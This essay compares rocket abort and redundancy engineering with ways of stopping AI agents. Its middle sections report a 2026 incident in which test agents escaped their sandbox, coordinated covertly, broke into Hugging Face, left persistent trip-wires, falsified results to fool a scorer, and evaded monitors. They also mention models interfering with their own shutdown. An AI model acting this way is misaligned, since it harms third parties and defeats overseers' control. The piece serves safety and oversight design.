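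This step-by-step selection was too complex for the time and staff NASA had available for the SLS, so engineers compared whole sets of triggers and credited each saved crew to the trigger that fired first. This gives a fair value for the set but can give misleading values for individual triggers, since one may get credit for crews that another would have saved almost as often. The step-by-step method has a similar problem, because a trigger's value depends on which ones the engineers have already chosen.

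### How far to trust the numbers

Lo and colleagues consider large uncertainties the biggest technical weakness of their method. The failure probabilities, blast models and warning times all have large errors, which the calculation multiplies together. The team calculated best, middle and worst cases, but would have needed much fuller simulations to estimate how likely the extremes were. Many of the inputs depend on engineers' judgement, which other experts then review.

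The method also assumes that the crew dies whenever the backup misses a failure, though some explosions are small and debris may miss the capsule. The results are therefore better for comparing sets of triggers than for predicting how many crews will survive.

### A false alarm on the Space Shuttle

On 29 July 1985, faulty sensors caused one of *Challenger*'s engines to shut down during the launch of STS-51-F, though the Shuttle still reached orbit. The alarm was designed to shut down an engine rather than start an escape, but engineers face the same problem in both cases of deciding when to believe a sensor.

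Each of the Shuttle's three main engines had two sensors measuring the temperature of its high-pressure fuel pump. An overheating pump could make the engine explode, so the engine's computer would shut the engine down if the temperature passed a limit called the redline. The sensors were thin platinum wires that had to work in extreme heat, and they had failed on earlier flights.

According to NASA's *STS 51-F National Space Transportation System Mission Report* (1985), one sensor on the first engine began to drift about two minutes after liftoff, and the other failed at 221 seconds. The computer rejected the second sensor's reading as false, which left nothing to check the first against. At 343 seconds the drifting sensor's reading passed the redline, but not by enough for the computer to reject it as impossible, so the computer shut down the engine.

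Other measurements suggested that the pump was healthy. NASA's *Sensors cited as cause of center engine shutdown on 51-F* (1985) explains that if the pump had been overheating, a valve should have moved to supply it with more power, but the valve had not moved. The engine's discharge pressures were also normal. *Challenger* was already high and fast enough to reach a lower orbit on two engines. If the engine had shut down a few seconds earlier, the crew might have had to land in Spain.

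The Shuttle's computers automatically disabled the same temperature limits on the other two engines. Jenny Howard, the flight controller responsible for the engines, had the crew turn them back on about seven minutes into the flight, once *Challenger* could reach a landing site across the Atlantic on a single engine. A second false alarm would no longer prevent a landing, so protection against an explosion was worth that risk.

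About a minute later, *Challenger* could no longer both land safely on one engine and drop its fuel tank in a safe place. It now needed both engines to reach orbit. Seconds after that, a sensor on the third engine passed the redline. According to NASA's newspaper account, the reading from the engine's other sensor then rose close to the limit, although the mission report puts it within the normal range throughout. Three successive readings above the redline, taken a second apart, could lead to a shutdown. Howard called for the crew to disable the limits again, and *Challenger* reached orbit.

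If the pump had been overheating, Howard's decision could have let the engine explode. She accepted that risk because losing a second engine had become so dangerous and three of the six sensors had already failed. Spacefacts' *Human Orbital Spaceflights* lists the first engine's shutdown as the only in-flight main engine shutdown in 135 Shuttle missions. Tom Holloway, who headed the flight directors' office, praised Howard's decision but would not say she had saved the Shuttle, because nobody could know whether the last sensor would have shut down the engine.

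## Can an AI system have an abort system?

A launch abort system has to detect a failure, decide to abort, get the crew away, leave the capsule in a safe state and allow for recovery. AI developers can do most of this for a system with a narrow task, but it is much harder for AI agents that can use the internet. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI noticed a problem eight days after the agents first ran commands on those servers. It needed ten more days to shut down the last running version of the main model's family.

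### Guards with something simple to fall back on

Engineers sometimes pair a complicated controller that they cannot fully verify with a simple one that they can. In the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s, the complicated controller normally runs the machine. A guard checks the machine's state many times a second and hands control to the simple controller when necessary.

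The difficult part is timing the handover. Let *R* be the set of states from which the simple controller can still keep the machine safe. At each step, the guard calculates every state the machine could be in by the next step, whatever the complicated controller does. If any of those states lies outside *R*, the guard switches to the simple controller, because one step later might be too late. This keeps the machine inside *R* even if the complicated controller is a neural network that nobody understands. The guarantee requires an accurate model of the machine, and the sensors, the guard and the simple controller all have to work.

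Aircraft engineers call this approach runtime assurance. The US Air Force uses a version of it on the F-16 fighter to protect pilots who black out or become disoriented. The system repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it pulled up now, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. If the path comes too close to the ground, the system rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up and returns control to the pilot. It waits until almost the last moment because pilots would switch off a system that kept interrupting their low flying.

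Bloomfield and Rushby call the region in which a system remains safe its viability domain. A guard can often check that the system is inside this region using a few outside measurements. In a nuclear reactor, for instance, it can use flows, temperatures, pressures and nuclear activity instead of a detailed model of the core. They recommend guards where a result is hard to construct but easy to check. Building a school timetable, for example, may take a computer hours, but a short program can confirm that no teacher is in two rooms at once. Similarly, a guard on an AI agent that issues refunds can block any refund larger than the original payment and pass the case to a person, without checking how the agent arrived at the figure.

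Driverless cars also have a safe state, though it depends on what is around them. A car that loses a sensor, or meets conditions it was not designed for, slows down and pulls over. In October 2023, a Cruise driverless car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. The car stopped, but its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, after which pulling over would have been sensible. The car then pulled over, dragging her about six metres. One stationary car is usually harmless, but dozens can block a fire engine. When a power cut put out traffic lights in the same city in December 2025, many of Waymo's driverless cars stopped in the road and added to the jams.

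### What should trigger a stop?

NASA's engineers could use simulations to work out how fast a healthy rocket might turn, but no physical law separates proper from improper conduct by an AI agent. Searching a server for unprotected passwords is part of an agent's job if the owner asked for a security test, but otherwise it is a break-in. OpenAI's technical report on the July incident adds that developers often want agents to find shortcuts, which makes it hard to draw this line during training.

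Some rules are still exact enough for a simple guard to enforce, such as a ban on an agent deleting backups or connecting to any address that isn't on an approved list. Misconduct made up of many individually permitted steps is harder to catch. Developers increasingly have a second AI model read the agent's actions and chain of thought (the reasoning the agent writes out as it works) and flag anything suspicious. Someone then has to decide how suspicious a run must look before it is stopped.

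This is difficult when misconduct is rare. Suppose a company runs agents a million times a day, and 10 of those runs need stopping. Its monitor misses 5% of those 10 and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the rest. On average, it will correctly stop 9.5 runs a day and wrongly stop about 1,000, so fewer than one stop in a hundred is justified. If a person spent ten minutes checking each stop, the company would need about 21 people working eight-hour days.

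The company could add a second, independent monitor with the same error rates, and either require both monitors to agree before stopping a run or let one stop it alone.

| Rule for stopping a run | Correct stops per day | Misses per day | False stops per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 9.5 | 0.5 | about 1,000 |
| Both monitors must agree | about 9 | about 1 | about 1 |
| Either monitor is enough | 9.975 | 0.025 | about 2,000 |

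As with paired sensors on the SLS, requiring both monitors to agree almost eliminates false stops but raises the share of misses, here from 5% to 9.75%. The gain would be smaller in practice, since monitors built on similar models tend to make the same mistakes. Whether it is worthwhile depends on what a missed run could do. Missing one a day may be acceptable if the 10 bad runs are cheating on spreadsheet exercises, but if one of them could break into a hospital's network, 1,000 false stops might be better.

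AI developers have an advantage over rocket engineers because a false abort ends a NASA mission, while a false alarm about an agent may only delay its work. A developer can save the state of the run, have someone look at it and then let it continue. A sensitive monitor could therefore pause runs freely, and developers could use a slower, more careful check to decide which ones to end. This works well only when nothing urgent depends on the paused run.

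### Stopping the agent and dealing with what it leaves behind

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can stop an agent by ending the program, cancelling the agent's passwords, cutting its network connection or switching off the machine. These are all easier than pulling a capsule off an exploding rocket, but they protect different people. An abort system moves the crew away from the danger. When an agent attacks someone else's servers, nobody can move the people at risk out of the way. Stopping the agent is more like firing the destruct charges on the SLS's boosters to protect people on the ground.

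An agent's work can also continue after the agent has stopped. In the July attack, agents installed a program on Hugging Face's servers that checked for new commands every five seconds. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, describes "trip-wires" that agents set up to send information to other agents after their own runs had ended. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found a decryption key and some code that earlier agents had left in a shared store, and used them to make themselves administrators again. A complete stop has to cover the agent and the accounts, programs and files it has created.

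Researchers have found that some capable models will interfere with their own shutdown if being shut down would prevent them from finishing a task. The means of stopping an agent should therefore be out of the agent's reach.

Bloomfield and Rushby describe a common engineering model in which a system can be in four states: working properly, in error, failed safely or with minimum loss, and failed with a loss. Engineers can try to prevent errors, correct them without interrupting service, make the system fail safely, or plan how to recover after a loss. They balance these options differently for each system.

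An agent does no further harm once it is idle, but the work it left unfinished might. Suppose an agent is moving a clinic's patient records and someone stops it after it has deleted the old copies but before it has finished writing the new ones. Stopping it then is worse than letting it finish. Database engineers solved a similar problem long ago by grouping changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. Agent developers can take a similar approach by saving copies before each stage and holding back irreversible actions until a person approves them.

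No such method can take back a sent email or a leaked secret. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish harms that leave a tolerable loss after recovery from harms that nobody can undo, such as the loss of secret information. Hugging Face could replace the passwords and keys that the agents stole, but it couldn't undo their download of four private code repositories.

Stopping a model can also harm people who rely on it. After the attack, Hugging Face's staff tried to use leading commercial models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. These false positives came during an emergency. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that determine how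 the model behaves, so anyone with suitable computers can run it. Hugging Face now advises others to have such a model tested and ready before they need it. Much like the simple controller in the Simplex architecture, it would be a less convenient fallback for when the usual system is unavailable.

GLM-5.2 was useful because no company could cut Hugging Face off from it. For the same reason, nobody could withdraw it if it turned out to be dangerous. A developer can switch off a model that runs only on its own servers, but once it publishes the weights, it can't control the copies.

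### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and use security flaws. Each agent had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of characters called a flag. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full abilities, so it left off the safeguards it applies to its products. The agents worked in a sandbox, an environment intended to isolate them from the internet and from one another. But they all had access to Artifactory, a service that supplied software packages.

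Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed during the incident. Stuck agents looked for other ways to get a passing score. They left messages for each other by creating folders in Artifactory, and they exploited flaws in it to reach the internet. METR counted about 1,200 agents on the resulting message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR's investigators think the agents mainly wanted to find out how the test was scored, rather than to steal answers. Many agents already had the right flag but kept going because they had read that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it, which OpenAI's version did not do.

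The table follows the account in OpenAI's technical report, except that the date on which Hugging Face cut off access comes from METR.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Reached the internet through Artifactory | An OpenAI team noticed forbidden internet access and message-board activity |
| 27 June | Scanned OpenAI's internal research network | A monitoring tool raised an alert; staff on call traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the test need not stop |
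| 4–7 July | Overloaded Artifactory until it failed | Staff found that agents had gained administrator access, rebuilt Artifactory and resumed testing |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again and started a new message board | No response |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and cut off access |
| 19 July | Took over part of OpenAI's research network | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff investigated |
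| 20 July | | OpenAI linked its agents to the attack and blocked ExploitGym from running |

The alert of 27 June was correct and came two weeks before the attack. Staff identified the message board but let the test continue, perhaps because network scanning looks fairly normal in a hacking test. The people who handled the Artifactory failure in early July did not realise what the message board meant, although another team at the company had seen activity on it in May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI missed several signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) accepts that some early signals should have led to a quicker response. In rocket terms, the sensors detected the failure, but there was no agreed rule for when their readings should lead to an abort.

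OpenAI did not stop the attack on Hugging Face. METR found that a large share of the agents' runs ended at the same moment around the start of 12 July, for reasons it could not establish. Hugging Face, whose own AI-assisted monitoring had detected the intrusion, shut out the rest the next day. The alert that led OpenAI to act on 19 July concerned its own network, and at first nobody at OpenAI connected it with Hugging Face.

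Once OpenAI's staff understood what had happened, in the first hours of 20 July, they disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. They later removed Artifactory from that research environment. By 23 July they had reportedly shut down everything that used the main model's family, and on 25 July they ended all training and use of the main model and the models derived from it. But another version from the same family had been running with little traffic, and they didn't shut it down until 29 July. Stopping every copy of a model is hard without a reliable list of where it is running. OpenAI says it is developing tools to find and halt tests across the company by type of task, agent or workload. This account of the response is OpenAI's own, since METR's investigation did not cover it.

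### Would better monitoring have been enough?

OpenAI already had monitors that read agents' chains of thought, but it was not running them on this test. It says the system it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. One agent described the attack in its reasoning as "arguably unauthorized" and then continued. But OpenAI adjusted its monitoring after the incident to recognise such behaviour, so catching the same incident is weaker evidence that it would catch the next one. And an alert on 27 June had reached the right people without stopping anything.

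OpenAI also tested its "auto-review" system, in which a second model examines certain risky actions before the agent can take them. In preliminary tests on records from the incident, the system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. It is closer to a guard than to a monitor that reports afterwards, because it can block an action before harm is done. But the reviewer is itself a large language model, so it lacks the simplicity that makes an ordinary guard trustworthy.

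Agents can also tamper with the evidence. About 7% of the records METR examined contained falsified results, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. Most of the falsification METR saw was in small trials, and the agents' reasoning suggested that they were trying to fool the automatic scorer rather than people. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors use. METR says that falsified results did appear in the records OpenAI gave it, though the steps needed to set up the deception were still visible there. Engineers who design abort triggers for rockets have to allow for sensors that often fail, but not for deliberately falsified readings.

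OpenAI's new rule deals more directly with what went wrong in June. Staff have 30 minutes after a severe alert reaches them to establish that it is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. Under this rule, doubt about whether the alert was false would have been enough reason for the staff on call to stop the test, even without proof of an attack.

Even 30 minutes can be long enough for agents to do damage. Agents first extracted secrets from a Hugging Face server on 11 July, and within 26 minutes they had posted passwords and keys for the company's systems on the message board. But they needed most of a day to gain administrator access to several groups of servers, so a pause after an hour would still have prevented much of the damage. OpenAI is working on tools that would end a test if nobody answered an alert, and eventually wants the most severe problems to trigger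 a fully automatic shutdown.

In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) offers criteria for deciding how much to automate, including how serious the consequences are, whether an action can be reversed and how quickly someone must act. Pausing an internal test is urgent and easy to reverse, so it is a good candidate for automation. Withdrawing a model that hospitals use is harder to reverse and not always as urgent. Ghanem would also let people halt a system as a last resort, because an attacker or a shared flaw may have compromised every automatic check. NASA similarly divides abort decisions between Orion's computers and its crew.

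OpenAI is also trying to make agents better at stopping themselves, and now rewards them in training for recognising that a task is broken, asking for clarification or giving up safely. A few agents in the incident refused to join the attack, but others were easily persuaded. One held back from running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but ran it after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. An agent's own restraint is a useful layer of protection, but it cannot replace an outside means of stopping the agent.

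### The pauses of August and September

In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. It moved staff to security and safety work and tested the defences of its research systems. On 26 August, it posted that its largest planned training run was still on hold. It started that run two days later, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

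The second pause followed another escape, in which a research model exploited a configuration error in September to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training and internal use resumed on 1 October. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes a new approach to containment that includes offline environments for training and testing.

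Before resuming, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of the strengthened systems. They succeeded in several ways, using previously unknown software flaws to escape their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and said it had found no route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. But *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, says that METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had found several weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. OpenAI had also told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving unauthorised activity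 by its agents.

Training is much easier to stop safely than an agent at work. A developer can save a partly trained model, switch off the computers and continue weeks later from the same point. Pausing mostly takes time and money, and OpenAI says its pause took a considerable amount of both. A pause in training is more like grounding a fleet than aborting a flight, because it prevents further accidents but doesn't help anyone already harmed. After *Challenger*, a presidential commission investigated, and the Shuttle did not fly for 32 months. The September incident was far less serious, so a much shorter pause is not surprising, but OpenAI itself decided when it was safe to resume.

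### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring an abort system. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Where appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. The Act does not define a safe state for any particular system, and doing so is harder for an agent halfway through moving a clinic's records than for an industrial press.

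Article 14 is not yet in force for these systems. Most of the duties on high-risk AI were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them that July. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as lifts and medical devices.

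Article 14 would not have covered the attack on Hugging Face even if it had been in force in July. Internal security testing is not one of the Act's high-risk uses, and the Act generally exempts research and testing done before a model is released. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents, but these duties do not include providing a stop button. The European Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall such a model. If the model's weights have been published, a recall could stop the developer from distributing it but could not retrieve copies already downloaded.

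California's legislature passed a broader bill, SB 1047, that would have required developers of the largest models to have a way to fully shut them down before training began. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. SB 53, a narrower law that took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, but does not require them to be able to shut a model down.

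## When does redundancy make a rocket more reliable?

Redundancy is meant to keep one broken part from ending a flight, so that the crew doesn't have to abort. How much it helps depends mainly on how often a spare fails for the same reason as the part it replaces.

### Voting with three computers

If a rocket's two flight computers disagree, at least one must be wrong, but nothing shows which. With three computers, the rocket can follow the two that agree.

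Suppose each computer fails with probability *p* during a flight, the failures are independent, and the voting itself never goes wrong. The system fails if at least two computers fail. The probability that a particular pair fails while the third computer works is *p*²(1 − *p*), and there are three possible pairs. The probability that all three fail is *p*³. The total is

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ = 3*p*² − 2*p*³

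If *p* is 1 in 1,000, the system fails about 3 times in a million flights, over 300 times less often than a single computer.

Voting helps only when *p*, the chance that each computer is wrong, is below one half. Above that, the majority is usually wrong, and adding computers makes a wrong result more likely. No one would fly a computer that failed on half its flights, but a program that is almost always right can still be wrong more than half the time on one unusual kind of input.

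### Failures with a common cause

Three computers in the same bay share its temperature and vibration, and often the same maintenance crew. The beta-factor method is a simple way to allow for this. As ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method* explains, engineers attribute a share of a part's failures, β, to causes that disable several parts at once, such as vibration, contamination or poor maintenance. They treat the rest as random failures of single parts. For three voting computers, the chance of failure becomes approximately

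β*p* + 3*q*² − 2*q*³, where *q* = (1 − β)*p*

If *p* is 1 in 1,000 and β is 10%, a common cause disables all three computers on 100 flights in a million. Independent failures add only 2.4 per million.

| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | System failures per million flights | Improvement over one computer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3 | 333 times |
| 1% | 13 | 77 times |
| 10% | 102 | 10 times |
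| 50% | 501 | 2 times |

With β at 10%, adding two more computers would barely reduce the failures, because the common cause would still disable all five once in 10,000 flights. Halving β would nearly halve the failures. Engineers might do that by putting the computers in separate bays with separate power supplies. *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, a paper in NASA's archive, states the general rule that no amount of redundancy can bring the chance of failure below the chance of the common cause.

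The right value of β is hard to find. *Common Cause Failure Modeling*, from NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, explains that launch vehicles have little failure data and that the records sometimes do not separate common-cause failures from independent ones. NASA's analysts therefore borrow general figures from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. In *Common Cause Failure Modeling: Aerospace vs. Nuclear*, Stott, Britton and colleagues question how well these figures apply to rockets, because the models behind them assume the testing routines of nuclear plants. A reactor's standby pump may sit idle for weeks between tests, while most parts of a launcher run once, for a few minutes. The 10% in the example is only an illustration, but the improvement from redundancy depends heavily on the value of β.

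Redundancy also makes a vehicle more complicated. Anderson, Stott and colleagues, in *Factors which Limit the Value of Additional Redundancy*, say NASA should consider complexity and common-cause failure, among other factors, before it makes redundancy a fixed rule for crewed launchers.

### Spare engines

A rocket has engine-out capability if it can complete its mission after losing an engine, as *Challenger* did in 1985. SpaceX's Falcon 9, which has nine engines on its first stage, needed this capability in October 2012 while launching a Dragon cargo capsule to the International Space Station. About 79 seconds after liftoff, one engine suddenly lost pressure and the rocket's computer shut it down. The other engines burned longer to compensate, and Dragon reached the station.

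Engine-out capability saved the main mission, but the rocket also carried a small Orbcomm communications satellite, which needed the upper stage to fire a second time. The upper stage had used extra propellant to compensate for the lost engine, so SpaceX could no longer meet NASA's requirement of near certainty that the second firing would finish safely, clear of the station. The stage did not fire again, and the satellite fell back into the atmosphere within days.

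SpaceX said the engine had not exploded, since it kept sending data after the shutdown. An explosion might have damaged the engines around it, and a rocket with more engines has more that could explode.

Suppose each engine fails once in 1,000 flights, and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the rocket. A rocket that needs all nine of its engines will fail on about 9 flights in 1,000. If it can keep flying after one engine shuts down, it will fail only when an engine explodes or two engines shut down. Explosions account for 9 × 0.0001, or 0.9 flights in 1,000, and double shutdowns for another 0.03. Engine-out capability therefore cuts the nine-engine rocket's failure rate almost tenfold, but the rocket is still hardly more reliable than one with a single engine, which fails on 1 flight in 1,000.

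If two in ten engine failures were explosions, the nine-engine rocket would fail on about 1.8 flights in 1,000, nearly twice as often as the single-engine one. It is more reliable only if fewer than about one engine failure in nine is an explosion. SpaceX puts protective barriers between the Falcon 9's engines to stop one failure from spreading to the others. The comparison also assumes that a large engine is as reliable as a small one. A company that builds nine small engines for every rocket gets far more practice at making and testing them, and that practice may affect reliability more than the differences calculated here.

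### Ariane 501

The Ariane 5 explosion that Nancy Leveson cites as a case of badly reused software was also a failure of redundancy. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996) reports the findings of the inquiry board that Lions chaired.

The Ariane 5 rocket had two inertial reference systems with identical hardware and software. One supplied data to the main computer, and the other ran alongside it as a backup. On 4 June 1996, about 30 seconds after liftoff, the backup's software tried to convert a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a 16-bit format, which cannot hold values above 32,767. The number was too large, and the resulting error shut down the backup's processor. About 0.05 seconds later, the active unit shut down for the same reason.

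The main computer now had no working unit to switch to. It treated the active unit's diagnostic message as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened. The rocket turned until it was flying at more than 20 degrees to the oncoming air and broke apart.

The calculation that failed was part of a routine for aligning the unit before liftoff and had no use in flight. Ariane 4's engineers had kept the routine running for a while after liftoff so that a late hold in the countdown would not force them to repeat an alignment of 45 minutes or more. They had needed this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 did not need it, but its engineers apparently preferred not to change software that worked. The number had always stayed within the limit on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as fast, which pushed the number over the limit.

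The engineers had found seven variables that might cause this kind of error and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected because they believed the values were physically limited or had a large safety margin, and because they wanted to keep the processor's workload below 80%. Lions found no evidence that anyone had checked the unprotected variables against Ariane 5's trajectory. A ground test using simulated data for that trajectory would have revealed the error.

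The shutdown rule shows how redundancy can do harm when engineers consider only one kind of failure. Ariane's engineers were thinking of random hardware faults, where it makes sense to shut down the broken unit and rely on the other. But here the rule switched off two units with healthy hardware because of a number the rocket did not need. Lions points out that both could have kept supplying their best estimates of the rocket's attitude. A third identical unit would have shut down as well. According to ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996), the European Space Agency planned to stop errors from shutting down the processor and to review how the rocket handled double failures.

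### The Shuttle's fifth computer

NASA had worried about a shared software error twenty years earlier. The Space Shuttle had to remain fully operational after one computer failure and return safely after a second. Its designers chose four main computers, so that three would still be able to vote after the first failure. All four ran the same software, so in 1976 NASA decided to give a fifth computer of the same type a different program, in case an error disabled the other four together.

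Garman (1981), who was deputy chief of NASA's spacecraft software division, describes the arrangement in *The "Bug" Heard 'Round the World*. IBM wrote the main software in Houston, and Rockwell wrote the backup in California. Both worked from the same requirements and used the same programming language and compiler, so a mistake in any of those could still have affected all five computers. The astronauts could hand control to the backup with a switch but could not hand it back.

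To be ready to take over at any moment, the backup had to follow the data that the main computers were fetching from the Shuttle's sensors. It also had to avoid picking up errors from a malfunctioning main computer, so it stopped using any channel on which it detected data being fetched at an unexpected time.

On 10 April 1981, about 20 minutes before the Shuttle's first planned launch, astronauts and technicians could not get the backup software to start properly. The fault was in the main software, which had been running without apparent trouble for almost 30 hours. Separate clocks never agree exactly, so the four main computers took the time from a shared queue of scheduled tasks. The first computer to be switched on was supposed to find its queue empty and use its own clock.

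About two years earlier, programmers had added a routine that left an entry in the queue. A year later, they lengthened a delay in that routine to solve an unrelated problem. From then on, each initial startup had a 1 in 67 chance of making the computer schedule nearly all its work one cycle late. A few tasks still ran on time. These appeared a cycle early to the backup, which stopped reading two of the four groups of channels that carried the most important flight data.

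The engineers cleared the problem by switching the computers off and on again, and *Columbia* flew two days late. In *STS-1 Failure to Sync*, Garman later called the fault otherwise benign. The main software could have flown the Shuttle with its timing slightly off, and the backup had correctly followed its rule about unexpected data. The connection between the two programs caused the delay, and it existed only because NASA had added the backup.

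Garman accepts that the backup protected the Shuttle against errors common to the four main computers. But he reports that people on the project still argued about whether it improved reliability overall, since it made the whole system more complex and forced changes to the main software late in development. Almost everyone working on the main software felt more comfortable having the backup. A two-day delay is minor compared with losing an orbiter, but we can't learn much from the episode about how well the backup would have flown the Shuttle, because it didn't have to take over.

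### Do separately written programs fail separately?

In N-version programming, several teams write programs to the same specification, and the programs run side by side. Two programs can be enough if the system has a safe state. In Gothenburg, Swedish State Railways ran two programs to control its signals, and a disagreement between them turned the signals red. A rocket in flight has no such safe state, so it needs at least three programs and a vote among them.

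Predictions of the benefit of multi-version programming usually assumed that programs written separately would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They gave 27 students at two universities the specification for a simplified anti-missile system. Each student wrote a program that used radar echoes to determine whether to launch an interceptor. The students knew why they had to work alone and were told not to discuss the project with one another.

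Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers accepted it. They then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a program that had already been through several million tests. A program failed a test if it crashed or got any of its 241 results wrong.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If the failures had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than 130 tests. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

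The published counts make it possible to calculate how well voting would have worked. The average program failed about 702 of the million tests. In the average group of three, at least two programs failed together on about 37 tests. Voting would therefore have cut failures about 19-fold, compared with more than 600-fold if the programs had failed independently. In the beta-factor model, this corresponds to roughly 5% of failures having a common cause. The calculation counts the vote as a failure whenever at least two programs fail, although they may sometimes give different wrong answers.

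About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found affected more than one program. Some students checked whether three points lay on a straight line by calculating the angle between them, but forgot one of the two angles that a straight line can produce. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gave wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding errors. Knight and Leveson attribute these mistakes to gaps in the students' knowledge of geometry and numerical methods, not to the specification.

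Neither the students' inexperience nor a common teacher adequately explains the shared failures. The student with the most experience of this kind of software, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory and Oak Ridge, wrote a program that shared several faults with others, and programs from both universities failed together. A more serious limitation is that the programs were small, with the longest at about 1,000 lines, and all solved the same problem. Knight and Leveson conclude that engineers cannot calculate the benefit of N-version programming by assuming that programs fail independently, but they do not claim that it never works. In 2026, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* and also found more shared failures than independence would predict.

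### Why some inputs defeat everyone

In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) explained that programs written independently can still fail together because some inputs are harder than others.

Imagine all the programs that competent programmers might write for a given specification. For each input *x*, let *θ*(*x*) be the share of those programs that fail on it. Two programs picked at random both fail on *x* with probability *θ*(*x*)². Averaged over all the inputs that occur in use, the chance that both fail is

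E[*θ*²] = (E[*θ*])² + Var(*θ*)

where E means an average and Var is the variance, a measure of how much *θ* differs from input to input. The first term is the product of the two programs' average failure rates, which is what independence would predict. The second is never negative, and it is zero only if practically every input is equally hard.

Suppose that out of every 1,000 inputs, 999 cause no program to fail and one causes half of all programs to fail. The average failure rate is then 1 in 2,000, so if failures were independent, two programs would fail together once in 4 million inputs. But the hard input occurs once in 1,000, and two randomly chosen programs both fail on it a quarter of the time. They therefore fail together once in 4,000 inputs, a thousand times more often than if their failures were independent.

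Eckhardt and Lee worked through a milder case, in which the average program fails on about two in 10,000 inputs and no input causes more than a tenth of the programs to fail. If the programs failed independently, five of them voting would be enough to bring the failure rate below one in a billion. With the uneven difficulty Eckhardt and Lee assumed, it would take seventeen. They had no real data on how difficulty varies, so the numbers only illustrate how large the error from assuming independence can be.

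If more than half of all programs fail on some input, adding more programs makes a correct vote on that input less likely. Eckhardt and Lee show that this can make a large group of programs worse than a small one, and in extreme cases worse than a single program.

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that deliberately use different methods. Each method then has its own pattern of difficulty, *θ*ₐ for one and *θ*ᵦ for the other. The chance that both programs fail becomes

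E[*θ*ₐ] × E[*θ*ᵦ] + Cov(*θ*ₐ, *θ*ᵦ)

The covariance, Cov, is positive if both methods tend to do badly on the same inputs and negative if one does well where the other does badly. When both teams use the same method, the covariance equals the variance in Eckhardt and Lee's formula.

A negative covariance makes the pair more reliable than it would be if failures were independent. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of input. Programs written by the first method fail on 2 in 1,000 inputs of one kind and never on the other, while programs written by the second method do the reverse. Each program fails on 1 in 1,000 inputs overall, so if failures were independent, both would fail on one input in a million. Instead, they never fail together. Littlewood shows in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* that the same can be true of hardware, if deliberately different parts are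 weak under different operating conditions.

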